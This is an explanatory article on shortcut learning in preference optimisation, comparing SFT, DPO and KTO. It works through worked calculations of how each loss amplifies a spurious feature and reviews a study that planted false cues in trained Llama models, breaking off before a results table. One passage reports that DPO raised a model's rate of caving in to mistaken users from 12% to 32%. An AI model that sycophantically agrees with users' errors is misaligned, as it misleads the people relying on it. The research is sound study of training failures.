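# Shortcut learning in preference optimisation compared with supervised fine-tuning

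## The training methods compared and what counts as a shortcut

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it, in a shorter round of training, to answer questions, follow instructions or refuse certain requests. One method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of example answers that someone has judged good. Another, preference optimisation, also uses bad answers. It usually trains on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one marked by a person or another model as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse).

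Preference data and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data both contain incidental patterns. Chosen answers may be longer than rejected ones, for example, or use more bullet points, and a model can learn these patterns instead of the quality the label was meant to indicate. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, start from the premise that methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are known to induce reliance on spurious correlations. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, offers a proof that DPO training on biased data increases the weight on an irrelevant cue. Both claims concern what DPO does with a biased dataset, not whether preference methods amplify such cues more than SFT would on the same examples. Shortcut learning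 is also a well-established failure of ordinary supervised learning.

The answer matters in practice because DPO is still widely used. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, attribute this to DPO needing less compute than methods that train on outputs the model generates during training, working in domains where answers can't be checked automatically, and providing a better starting point than SFT alone for later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

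### Supervised fine-tuning

In one example, the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" The chosen answer reads "Six minutes from the boil, then cold water. Hope this helps!" and the rejected answer reads "Fifteen minutes from the boil." The rater preferred the six-minute answer because fifteen minutes gives a hard yolk, not because of the friendly closing phrase.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected answer (the loser). The SFT loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

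$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the whole chosen answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, including both "Hope" and "Six". The formula does not use the rejected answer.

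SFT is normally the stage before preference optimisation, but researchers also use it as an alternative to preference optimisation by running it on the chosen responses in a preference dataset. A fair comparison needs this second version, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call Preferred-FT in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, Preferred-FT did not significantly improve on the model they started from, while DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as judge.

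### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ scores an answer. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, which has usually already gone through SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly training penalises that movement, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model.

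This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. It is positive when training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model and negative when training has made it less likely. The second term depends on the prompt alone. DPO then borrows the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since both answers share a prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels, and there is no need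 for a separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. The step is weighted in proportion to $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly and small once it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Without this weighting, the model can degenerate.

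For the egg question, the training signal is the contrast between two answers. They differ in cooking time and closing phrase, and the label doesn't distinguish between these differences.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Pairs are expensive to collect. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is cheap, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a method that needs only that. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. The loss is

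$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and beta appears separately. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. Both are 1 by default. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues would raise $\lambda_D$ to between 10 and 15.

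The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, roughly the log-ratio of an average output. A desirable answer gains value only to the extent that its log-ratio exceeds $z_0$, so making all answers in the style of the good examples more likely helps little if $z_0$ rises too. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the model at every step, so the training code estimates it. The code pairs each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's answer, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. It treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing gradients.

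In DPO, beta comes from the penalty on drifting away from the reference model, whereas in KTO it sets how quickly the value function flattens out. The practical effect is similar, but good settings for one method may not suit the other, so using identical settings for both does not necessarily make a comparison fair. The best learning rate for KTO, for example, is usually 2 to 10 times the best one for DPO.

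Ethayarajh and colleagues run KTO on preference pairs by splitting each pair into two examples, labelling the chosen answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable. They call this labelling a naive assumption. The egg question becomes "six minutes" with a thumbs-up and "fifteen minutes" with a thumbs-down, and the loss has no term that compares the two directly.

### One pair under three losses

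To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the reference model gives the chosen egg answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, with $\beta = 0.1$. Model A makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than the reference model does. Model B makes both less likely, but lowers the rejected one more. For KTO, let $z_0$ be 0 before training and 1 for both trained models.

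| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen answer | −40 | −36 | −42 |
| Log-probability of rejected answer | −38 | −43 | −49 |
| SFT loss | 40 | 36 | 42 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| KTO loss, chosen answer | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| KTO loss, rejected answer | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Model B has a higher SFT loss than the untrained model. Models A and B have the same DPO loss, since the gap between the two implicit rewards is 0.9 in both cases. KTO falls between SFT and DPO because each answer has its own loss, and the loss for the chosen answer has gone up in model B. Model B is plausible, since Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate makes the implicit rewards of good and bad answers fall together.

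The rejected answers can therefore affect the results of DPO and KTO, but not those of SFT, which trains only on the chosen answers.

### Spurious features, shortcuts and contamination

A spurious feature is a property that correlates with better answers in the training data but does not make them better, such as the phrase "Hope this helps!" In Moya and colleagues' test, changing a spurious feature while holding real quality fixed should not change people's preferences. Real raters may fail this test, because some prefer longer or more formal answers of equal quality. The definition allows for this because it is partly a design decision. A feature counts as spurious when the developer does not want it to influence the model, whether or not it influenced the raters. For example, length is spurious in answers to a question about eggs, but perhaps not in answers to a request for a detailed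 travel plan.

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious feature instead of the intended quality. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A model that ranks any answer ending with "Hope this helps!" above any answer without it has learned a shortcut. If a model gives the right cooking time and then adds the phrase, it has picked up a habit, which may be annoying but has not replaced the intended quality.

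The contamination rate is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature goes with the chosen answer. Researchers who compared SFT, DPO and KTO across 162 trained models, for instance, set the strength of the false cue at 10% or 90%. The rate does not by itself fix how useful the cue is, and here a measure from Curci and colleagues helps. They treat a feature $f$ as something present (1) or absent (0) in an answer and ask how often it alone would identify the chosen one, with a coin flip when both answers match:

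$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w)>f(y_l)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}P\big(f(y_w)=f(y_l)\big).$$

Suppose 10 of 100 pairs have the closing phrase only in the chosen answer. If the other 90 pairs lack the phrase, picking the answer that has it, and guessing when neither does, is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. If the other 90 have it only in the rejected answer, picking the answer without the phrase is right 90% of the time. The contamination rate is 10% in both datasets, but in the second the phrase is a strong cue for the rejected answer.

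### Three measurements

Experimenters look for shortcuts in three ways, and a method can do badly on one measure and well on another.

One measure of shortcut learning is accuracy on test data where the correlation is absent or reversed. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) paired safe and unsafe answers and always labelled the safe one as preferred. They inserted emojis so that the safe answer usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. A model that had learned to prefer the answer with more emojis would usually choose the wrong one in the test.

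Another measure is how often the feature appears in the model's writing. Amplification means that the trained model shows the feature more often than the chosen answers it learned from. The idea comes from work on social bias. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) counts bias as amplified when a bias score is higher on a model's predictions for new images than on the training data. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, found that amplification in classifiers occurs mainly when group membership is easier to recognise than the class being predicted. A closing phrase is likewise easier to recognise than a wrong cooking time, but their result concerns classifiers and may not carry over to models that write text.

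Another measure is change from the starting checkpoint, the saved state of the model before the training stage in question. Suppose 60% of chosen answers end with "Hope this helps!" and the starting model uses the phrase 20% of the time. If SFT brings it to 50% and DPO to 58%, DPO has moved the model further, but neither method has amplified the phrase, because both rates are still below the 60% in the chosen answers. DPO would have amplified it if it had reached 70%. Some behaviours can only be compared with the checkpoint. For example, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a model's rate of caving in to mistaken users rose from 12% to 32% after DPO, and by less than half as much after SFT on the same chosen answers.

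The word "amplification" is used in more than one sense. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. It counted the trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score out of 100 was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait. By that standard, amplification was rare under SFT and reliable under DPO. But the DPO runs that amplified the trait carried the model's weights over from one cycle to the next, while the standard SFT runs restarted from the original model each time. When DPO restarted too, the amplification mostly disappeared. Much of the difference between SFT and DPO therefore came from continual training, so it is weak evidence about the effects of the two losses.

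### What a low accuracy shows

Low accuracy on a test without the cue does not by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut. A model that has learned only to prefer answers with the closing phrase must guess when the phrase is removed from every test pair, so it scores 50%, the same as a model that has learned nothing. The two models differ when the phrase is present: the first scores 100% if the phrase goes with the better answer and 0% if it goes with the worse one, while the second still scores 50% in both cases.

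Accuracy can also be low because the task is too hard for a small model, or because the learning rate suits DPO but leaves KTO undertrained. Useful controls are the starting checkpoint's score on the same test and the score of a model trained the same way on data without the false cue. If the model trained without the cue scores just as low, the cue did not cause the low accuracy.

A more direct check uses pairs that differ in the spurious feature and in nothing else, such as the six-minute answer with and without "Hope this helps!" For each such pair, Moya, Matlia and colleagues take the difference between the two implicit rewards, $m_n$, and average the squares over $N$ pairs:

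$$E_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2.$$

The result is zero when adding or removing the phrase leaves the implicit reward unchanged, and it grows as the model relies more on the phrase, whether the phrase raises or lowers the reward. They apply it to DPO, but the formula needs only a trained model and its starting checkpoint, so it would work for an SFT model too. If a model scores badly on the egg questions but its $E_{\text{cf}}$ for the closing phrase is near zero, something other than reliance on that phrase is causing the bad score.

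## A worked calculation of what each objective does with an irrelevant feature

If the closing phrase "Hope this helps!" is the only thing that varies between answers, the three losses are simple enough to solve by hand. The calculation uses a log-linear model, which describes each answer by a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$ and has one adjustable weight per feature in $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))}{Z_\theta(x)}.$$

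The normaliser $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Real language models learn their own features and produce answers token by token, so the percentages below describe what each loss favours but do not predict how any particular model will behave.

Here the single feature is 1 if an answer ends with the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The starting model uses the phrase half the time. Let $w$ be the change in the feature's weight during training. Raising the weight by $w$ multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^w$, so the trained model uses it with probability $\sigma(w)$. Suppose the phrase appears in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones, independently within each pair.

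### SFT matches the chosen answers

In a log-linear model, the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the answer's features minus the average features of the model's own answers. SFT therefore stops when these agree on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\phi(x,y_w)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\phi(x,y)\big].$$

The left side is how often the phrase appears in the chosen answers, and the right side is how often the model uses it. SFT converges to 60%, with $w=\log 1.5\approx 0.41$. The condition includes neither the starting rate nor the rate among rejected answers, so a model that began by using the phrase 1% of the time would also end at 60%.

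SFT at its optimum therefore cannot amplify a feature if experimenters sample answers in proportion to the model's probabilities. But developers commonly sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely outputs even likelier. In this calculation, a temperature $T$ turns odds of 1.5 into $1.5^{1/T}$. At 0.7, the temperature that Ethayarajh and colleagues used in one set of evaluations, the phrase appears 64% of the time. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the phrase appears every time. An experiment can thus find amplification after SFT that comes from the sampling rather than the loss.

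### DPO matches the odds between winners and losers

The normaliser cancels within each pair, so the gap between the two implicit rewards is $\beta w\,\Delta\phi$, where $\Delta\phi$ is 1 if only the chosen answer has the phrase, −1 if only the rejected answer has it, and 0 if both or neither have it. The loss on a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta w\,\Delta\phi)$. Moya and colleagues point out that this is logistic regression on feature differences.

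The phrase is in the chosen answer alone in $0.6\times0.6=36\%$ of pairs and in the rejected answer alone in $0.4\times0.4=16\%$. In the other 48% the answers match, and those pairs exert no pull on $w$. The optimum is where the remaining pulls balance:

$$0.36\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta w)\big]=0.16\,\sigma(\beta w)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{\beta w}=\frac{0.36}{0.16}=2.25.$$

DPO thus multiplies the starting odds by $2.25^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the model uses the phrase 69% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is $2.25^{10}$, about 3,325, and the model uses the phrase 99.97% of the time.

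The size of the jump comes from the definition of the implicit reward. Among pairs that differ in the phrase, the answer with it wins 69% of the time, which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of 0.81. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, so when $\beta$ is 0.1 the log-ratio has to differ by 8.1. In RLHF terms, the reward for the phrase is small, but the penalty for pursuing it is even smaller. At $\beta=2$, DPO would reach exactly 60%, as SFT does, and at larger values it would stay below 60%. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 0.1 works best for DPO in most settings, which is well inside the range where DPO's optimum amplifies the phrase beyond 60%.

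DPO's optimum also depends on where training starts. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum is 97% when DPO starts from 1%. If developers first run SFT on the same chosen answers and use the result as the reference model, DPO starts at 60%, and its optimum is 99.98% with $\beta=0.1$ or 77% with $\beta=1$.

The result also depends on how the feature is distributed across pairs. Suppose exactly one answer in every pair has the phrase. The chosen answer still has it 60% of the time and the rejected one 40%, but the odds that the answer with the phrase wins are now only 1.5, and DPO with $\beta=1$ ends at 60%. Suppose instead that 20% of pairs have the phrase in the chosen answer alone, 40% have it in both, and none have it in the rejected answer alone, which gives the same rates. No pair now favours an answer without the phrase over one with it, so the loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, and DPO approaches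 100% at any $\beta$. The accuracy measure from Curci and colleagues is 60% in all three datasets. The rate DPO reaches therefore depends on the number of counterexamples as well as the cue's accuracy.

The calculation so far concerns relative odds, which are all that DPO constrains. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. SFT's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 1. DPO's loss is zero for a model that assigns 0.2, 0 and 0.8, even though the first answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2. In the one-feature model, every answer either has the phrase or lacks it, so the odds determine how often the phrase appears. This doesn't hold for a language model, which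 can move probability to answers outside the dataset, with or without the phrase.

### KTO follows the majority

Splitting each pair into two labelled examples means that answers with the phrase are desirable 60% of the time and answers without it 40% of the time. Write $u_1$ and $u_0$ for $\beta(r_\theta-z_0)$ on answers with and without the phrase. With equal weights on desirable and undesirable examples, the average KTO loss is

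$$\tfrac12-0.1\,\big[\sigma(u_1)-\sigma(u_0)\big].$$

When $z_0$ is held constant in the gradients, every step makes the phrase more likely, so its probability has no equilibrium below 100% for any value of $\beta$.

DPO and KTO weight counterexamples differently. As the model favours the phrase more strongly, it ranks the 16% of contrary pairs more wrongly, and DPO gives them more weight until they cancel the other 36%. In KTO, the size of an example's gradient depends on how far its log-ratio is from $z_0$, not on whether the label agrees with the model. Desirable and undesirable answers that contain the phrase therefore have equal and opposite gradients. More of these answers are desirable, so the net update always favours the phrase.

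This agrees with a theorem that Ethayarajh and colleagues prove about contradictory labels. If a share $p > 1/2$ of the labels for a prompt favours answer $a$ over answer $b$, DPO's optimal odds for $a$ are the reference model's odds times $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. Setting $p=0.36/0.52$, the phrase's share of wins among pairs that differ, gives the same factor of $2.25^{1/\beta}$. For KTO with equal weights, they show that the loss falls as the implicit reward of $a$ rises and as that of $b$ falls, and conclude that the optimal model always gives $a$.

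They regard this as an advantage, since minority labels may be mistakes, and note that DPO can keep favouring the minority answer if the reference model gives it a much higher probability. When the feature is irrelevant, these properties favour DPO instead. If the phrase is in 51% of chosen answers and 49% of rejected ones, KTO's updates still lead to using it 100% of the time, while DPO with $\beta=0.1$ stops at 69%. In the original 60/40 dataset, a reference model that uses the phrase 10% of the time limits DPO with $\beta=1$ to 20%.

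*Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that KTO has the same optimum as DPO and RLHF when the two weights are equal and the data contain as many desirable as undesirable examples. The one-feature dataset meets both conditions and is a counterexample. With $\beta=1$, DPO's optimum is for the model to use the phrase 69% of the time. KTO's loss is 0.480 at 69% and 0.459 at 88%, so 69% cannot be KTO's optimum.

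### A feature equally common in good and bad answers

Now suppose the phrase appears in 90% of chosen answers and also in 90% of rejected ones, perhaps because the same model wrote both and ends almost all its answers with it. SFT trains the model to use the phrase 90% of the time. For DPO, 9% of pairs have the phrase only in the chosen answer and 9% only in the rejected one. Their effects cancel, so the model stays at 50%. With equal weights, KTO's loss is 0.5 whatever the model does, so training with KTO doesn't change the model's use of the phrase either.

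The phrase does not indicate which answer is better in this dataset, so SFT learns a habit rather than a shortcut in the sense of the previous section. But SFT has no access to the rejected answers, so it would treat a phrase that did mark good answers the same way. It therefore reproduces whatever is common in the chosen answers, useful or not, while DPO and KTO can turn a slight imbalance between chosen and rejected answers into a near-certainty.

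The table gives the optimum for several datasets. Each calculation starts from a rate of 50% and assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent. For KTO, the table gives the rate that the updates lead towards.

| Phrase in chosen answers | Phrase in rejected answers | SFT | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | KTO, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 69% | 99.97% | 100% |
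| 51% | 49% | 51% | 52% | 69% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 14% | almost 0% | 0% |

The row with 10% and 0% shows the dataset from the previous section, in which the phrase was barely better than chance at identifying the winner. DPO's optimum for this dataset is still a model that always uses the phrase. In the last row, SFT raises the rate from 50% to 60%, while DPO lowers it.

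In the 90/90 case, the protection from both preference methods is easily lost. If the reference model has already gone through SFT on those chosen answers, it starts with the phrase in 90% of its answers, and DPO leaves that rate unchanged. KTO has no net effect on the phrase only when desirable and undesirable examples have equal total weight, but Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a desirable-to-undesirable ratio from 1 to 1.5. Above 1, the extra weight on desirable examples acts much like SFT, and with $\beta=0.1$ the phrase would settle close to 90%. Consistent with this, when they trained KTO on desirable examples alone with $\beta=0.01$, it averaged 29.6 across six benchmarks, against 29.7 for SFT on the same data.

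### Adding real quality to the model

The model so far has no representation of answer quality. Moya and colleagues add one by dividing the features into causal ones, $\phi_c$, which determine quality, and spurious ones, $\phi_s$, which do not. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the change in the weights from the reference model, $\mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$ the average feature difference between chosen and rejected answers, and $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$ the matrix of average products of pairs of feature differences. The subscripts $c$ and $s$ denote the causal and spurious parts.

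Logistic regression generally has no closed-form solution, so they assume that the margin $\beta\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ is much smaller than 1 for nearly all pairs. This lets them replace $\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $\tfrac12+\tfrac{z}{4}$. The optimum then solves $\Sigma\tilde\theta^\star=\tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu$, and its spurious part is

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star=\frac{2}{\beta}\,S_s^{-1}\big(\mu_s-\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c\big),$$

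where $S_s=\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}$. With one causal and one spurious feature, this simplifies to

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

Moya and colleagues state in Theorem 4.1 that a spurious feature generically acquires weight ($\tilde\theta_s^\star\neq0$) if $\mu_s\neq0$ or $\Sigma_{sc}\neq0$, provided that $\Sigma$ is positive definite, meaning that no feature difference is redundant. They call the first condition mean spurious bias, where the feature is more common on one side of the pairs, as in the 60/40 example. They call the second correlation leakage, where differences in the feature correlate with differences in quality.

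Leakage gives a feature negative weight when the feature tends to accompany quality but is equally common in chosen and rejected answers overall, because the formula has a minus sign. For example, if better answers are usually longer, yet winners and losers are equally long on average, then among answers of equal quality, the longer one must have lost more often than it won. The later paper by Moya and colleagues on selecting ties describes spurious differences as inheriting the predictive signal of the causal ones, which suggests a positive weight instead.

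The two terms can also cancel. Suppose an answer's length depends on its quality plus random variation, so that $\Delta\phi_s=k\,\Delta\phi_c+\text{noise}$. Then $\mu_s=k\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_{cs}=k\Sigma_{cc}$, so the numerator is zero. Both conditions of the theorem hold, and the spurious weight is zero. The exact DPO loss also gives zero spurious weight in a broader case. If raters choose on quality alone, as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and the trained model's features fully capture quality, then logistic regression recovers the true weights on those features and puts zero weight on all others.

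The word "generically" covers these exceptions, since they would almost never arise for randomly chosen $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. But developers hope for raters who respond only to quality, so this exception deserves more attention than its rarity suggests. DPO's optimum needs some further cause to rely on a feature. Raters may like the feature, or the model may represent quality so poorly that the feature stands in for it. Whoever built the dataset may also have added the feature after deciding which answer wins, as experimenters do when they plant a false cue.

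### How good is the straight-line approximation?

In the 60/40 example, $\mu_s=0.36-0.16=0.2$ and $\Sigma_{ss}=0.36+0.16=0.52$. With no causal feature, the formula gives a weight of $2\times0.2/(0.52\beta)=0.769/\beta$. The exact weight is $\log(2.25)/\beta=0.811/\beta$, so the approximation is about 5% too low. At $\beta=0.1$, the approximation gives a rate of 99.95% instead of 99.97%. A small $\beta$ does not by itself make the approximation inaccurate, because the optimal weight is proportional to $1/\beta$ and the margin at the optimum therefore stays at 0.81.

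The formula is much less accurate once the model can also learn quality. Suppose a second feature, the correct cooking time, appears in 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, independently of the phrase. The exact DPO weights are $2.77/\beta$ for the cooking time and still $0.811/\beta$ for the phrase. The formula gives $1.70/\beta$ for the cooking time and $0.377/\beta$ for the phrase, which is less than half the phrase's exact weight. Margins reach 3.6, far too large for the small-margin assumption. Moya and colleagues report that, in their log-linear experiments, the closed form becomes inaccurate when margins grow, and that second-order terms restore the agreement.

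This two-feature example also shows the difference between amplification and shortcut learning. With $\beta=1$, a DPO model that starts at 50% on both features ends up giving the correct time in 94% of its answers and the phrase in 69%, compared with 80% and 60% for SFT. DPO amplifies both features, but correctness more. A correct answer without the phrase still has a higher implicit reward than a wrong answer with it (2.77 against 0.81). If a test put the phrase only in the wrong answers, the model would still prefer the correct answer every time, although a count of closing phrases would show that DPO had made them more common.

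Theorem 4.1 is only about DPO. SFT also gives the phrase a nonzero weight, 0.41 in the 60/40 example, so comparing the methods requires the size of the weight, which for SFT comes from the matching condition. The proof in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* is also only about DPO. It describes the weight on the irrelevant cue as growing iteratively during DPO training. In the one-feature model, the phrase's weight does grow at first, but it stops growing once $\beta w$ reaches 0.81, unless the dataset contains no counterexamples, in which case it grows without limit. The paper also describes SFT as learning spurious correlations from its own data before DPO begins.

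### Training usually stops before the optimum

These are all optima, and a short training run may not come near them. At the start of training in the 60/40 example, the gradient on $w$ is 0.1 for SFT and $0.1\beta$ for DPO, so with $\beta=0.1$ SFT's gradient is ten times as large. KTO's is a quarter of DPO's when averaged over single examples. Under plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, after a dozen steps SFT has almost reached 60% and DPO is at 53%. DPO passes 60% after about 42 steps and 99% after about 700. KTO takes about 160 steps to pass 60% and about 1,900 to pass 99%.

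An experimenter who compared all three after 20 steps would conclude that SFT picks up the phrase most readily, but after 1,000 steps would conclude the opposite. These numbers don't carry over directly to real training. Common optimisers such as AdamW adjust each update according to the size of recent gradients, which removes much of SFT's head start, and developers choose different learning rates for different methods. Still, real runs are often brief. In one comparison of DPO and KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained for one pass through the data.

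Stopping early does not always reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Moya and colleagues show that the first DPO step changes the weights in proportion to $\mu$, so any feature that is more common in chosen answers gains weight, whether or not quality explains the difference. In the example where length depends on quality plus noise, the optimal weight on length is zero, but the first step makes the weight positive. It falls only with further training, as the model learns to use quality itself.

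## Keywords, dates and answer position as false cues in 162 trained models

In the one-feature calculation, SFT reproduces a cue as often as it appears in the chosen answers, while DPO and KTO exaggerate it if training runs long enough. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI planted false cues in the training data of real models and measured how accurate the models were afterwards. They started from three Llama models, with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

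The study used nine purpose-built datasets, each in two versions, with contamination rates of 10% and 90%. Training three models on every version with SFT, DPO and KTO separately produced 162 trained models (3 models × 9 datasets × 2 contamination rates × 3 training methods). Each combination was run only once, so the results don't show how much a score would vary if the same training were repeated.

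### Two ways to plant a cue

Shuieh and colleagues call their first kind of cue "feature ambiguity", in which the chosen answer contains a word or pattern that correctness doesn't require and the rejected answer lacks it. In their example, 90% of the correct answers to questions about a document contain an irrelevant date, such as 1947, and none of the incorrect answers do. A model might learn that answers containing dates are more likely to be right, and start adding dates to answers that don't need them.

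The second kind is distributional narrowness, where the training data cover only a small part of the real task. If every correct answer in a set of maths problems lies between 1 and 5, a model might learn to guess a number in that range, which would work in training but fail on ordinary problems. Similar problems arise by accident in real training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found models that reject true facts when a question comes in a particular format, and traced such failures to unbalanced or underspecified batches of training data.

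Eight of the nine datasets are listed below. In the ninth, the chosen answers withhold the answer to a document question.

| Dataset | Planted pattern | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, keyword | Correct answers contain a set word, such as "answer" or "was" | Feature ambiguity |
| Documents, date | Correct answers contain a date | Feature ambiguity |
| Documents, late position | Correct answers come from the last 70% of the passage | Feature ambiguity |
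| Maths, common words | Correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | Feature ambiguity |
| Maths, narrow range | Correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | Distributional narrowness |
| Instructions, word limit | Correct responses end every sentence with a special word | Feature ambiguity |
| Instructions, excluded word | Correct responses avoid one word but include a special final word | Feature ambiguity |
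| Instructions, tiny vocabulary | Correct responses draw on three words: "answer", "of" and "was" | Distributional narrowness |

The document questions come from QuAC, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the maths problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The instruction prompts ask for writing that follows stated constraints, such as a maximum sentence length. Shuieh and colleagues check the maths and instruction responses with simple rules and use another language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge the document answers. The test questions cover a wider range than the training data. The researchers did not manipulate length in any dataset, although they cite earlier findings that preference-trained models learn to write longer answers.

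The sample pairs raise some doubt about whether the planted patterns are spurious. In the sample from the date dataset, the question is when the motorcycle racer Marc Márquez made his world championship debut. The chosen answer gives the date, 13 April 2008, while the rejected answer describes him as the youngest Spanish rider to reach a podium. A model that learned to prefer the answer with a date would be learning how to answer a "when" question. In the sample from the word-limit dataset, the user asks for every sentence to end with "upon", so including the special word is part of following the prompt.

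The sample from the narrow-range dataset has a different problem. The original answer to a question about baseball cards is 20, and an added instruction to divide the result by 20 reduces it to 1. The chosen solution does the division, while the rejected one correctly reaches 20, notes that the division remains and stops. If other problems in the dataset work this way, a model could learn to associate small answers with an instruction to divide, which would do no harm on ordinary test problems without the instruction.

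### Accuracy at 10% and 90% contamination

The table shows the percentage of correct responses, averaged over the three model sizes.

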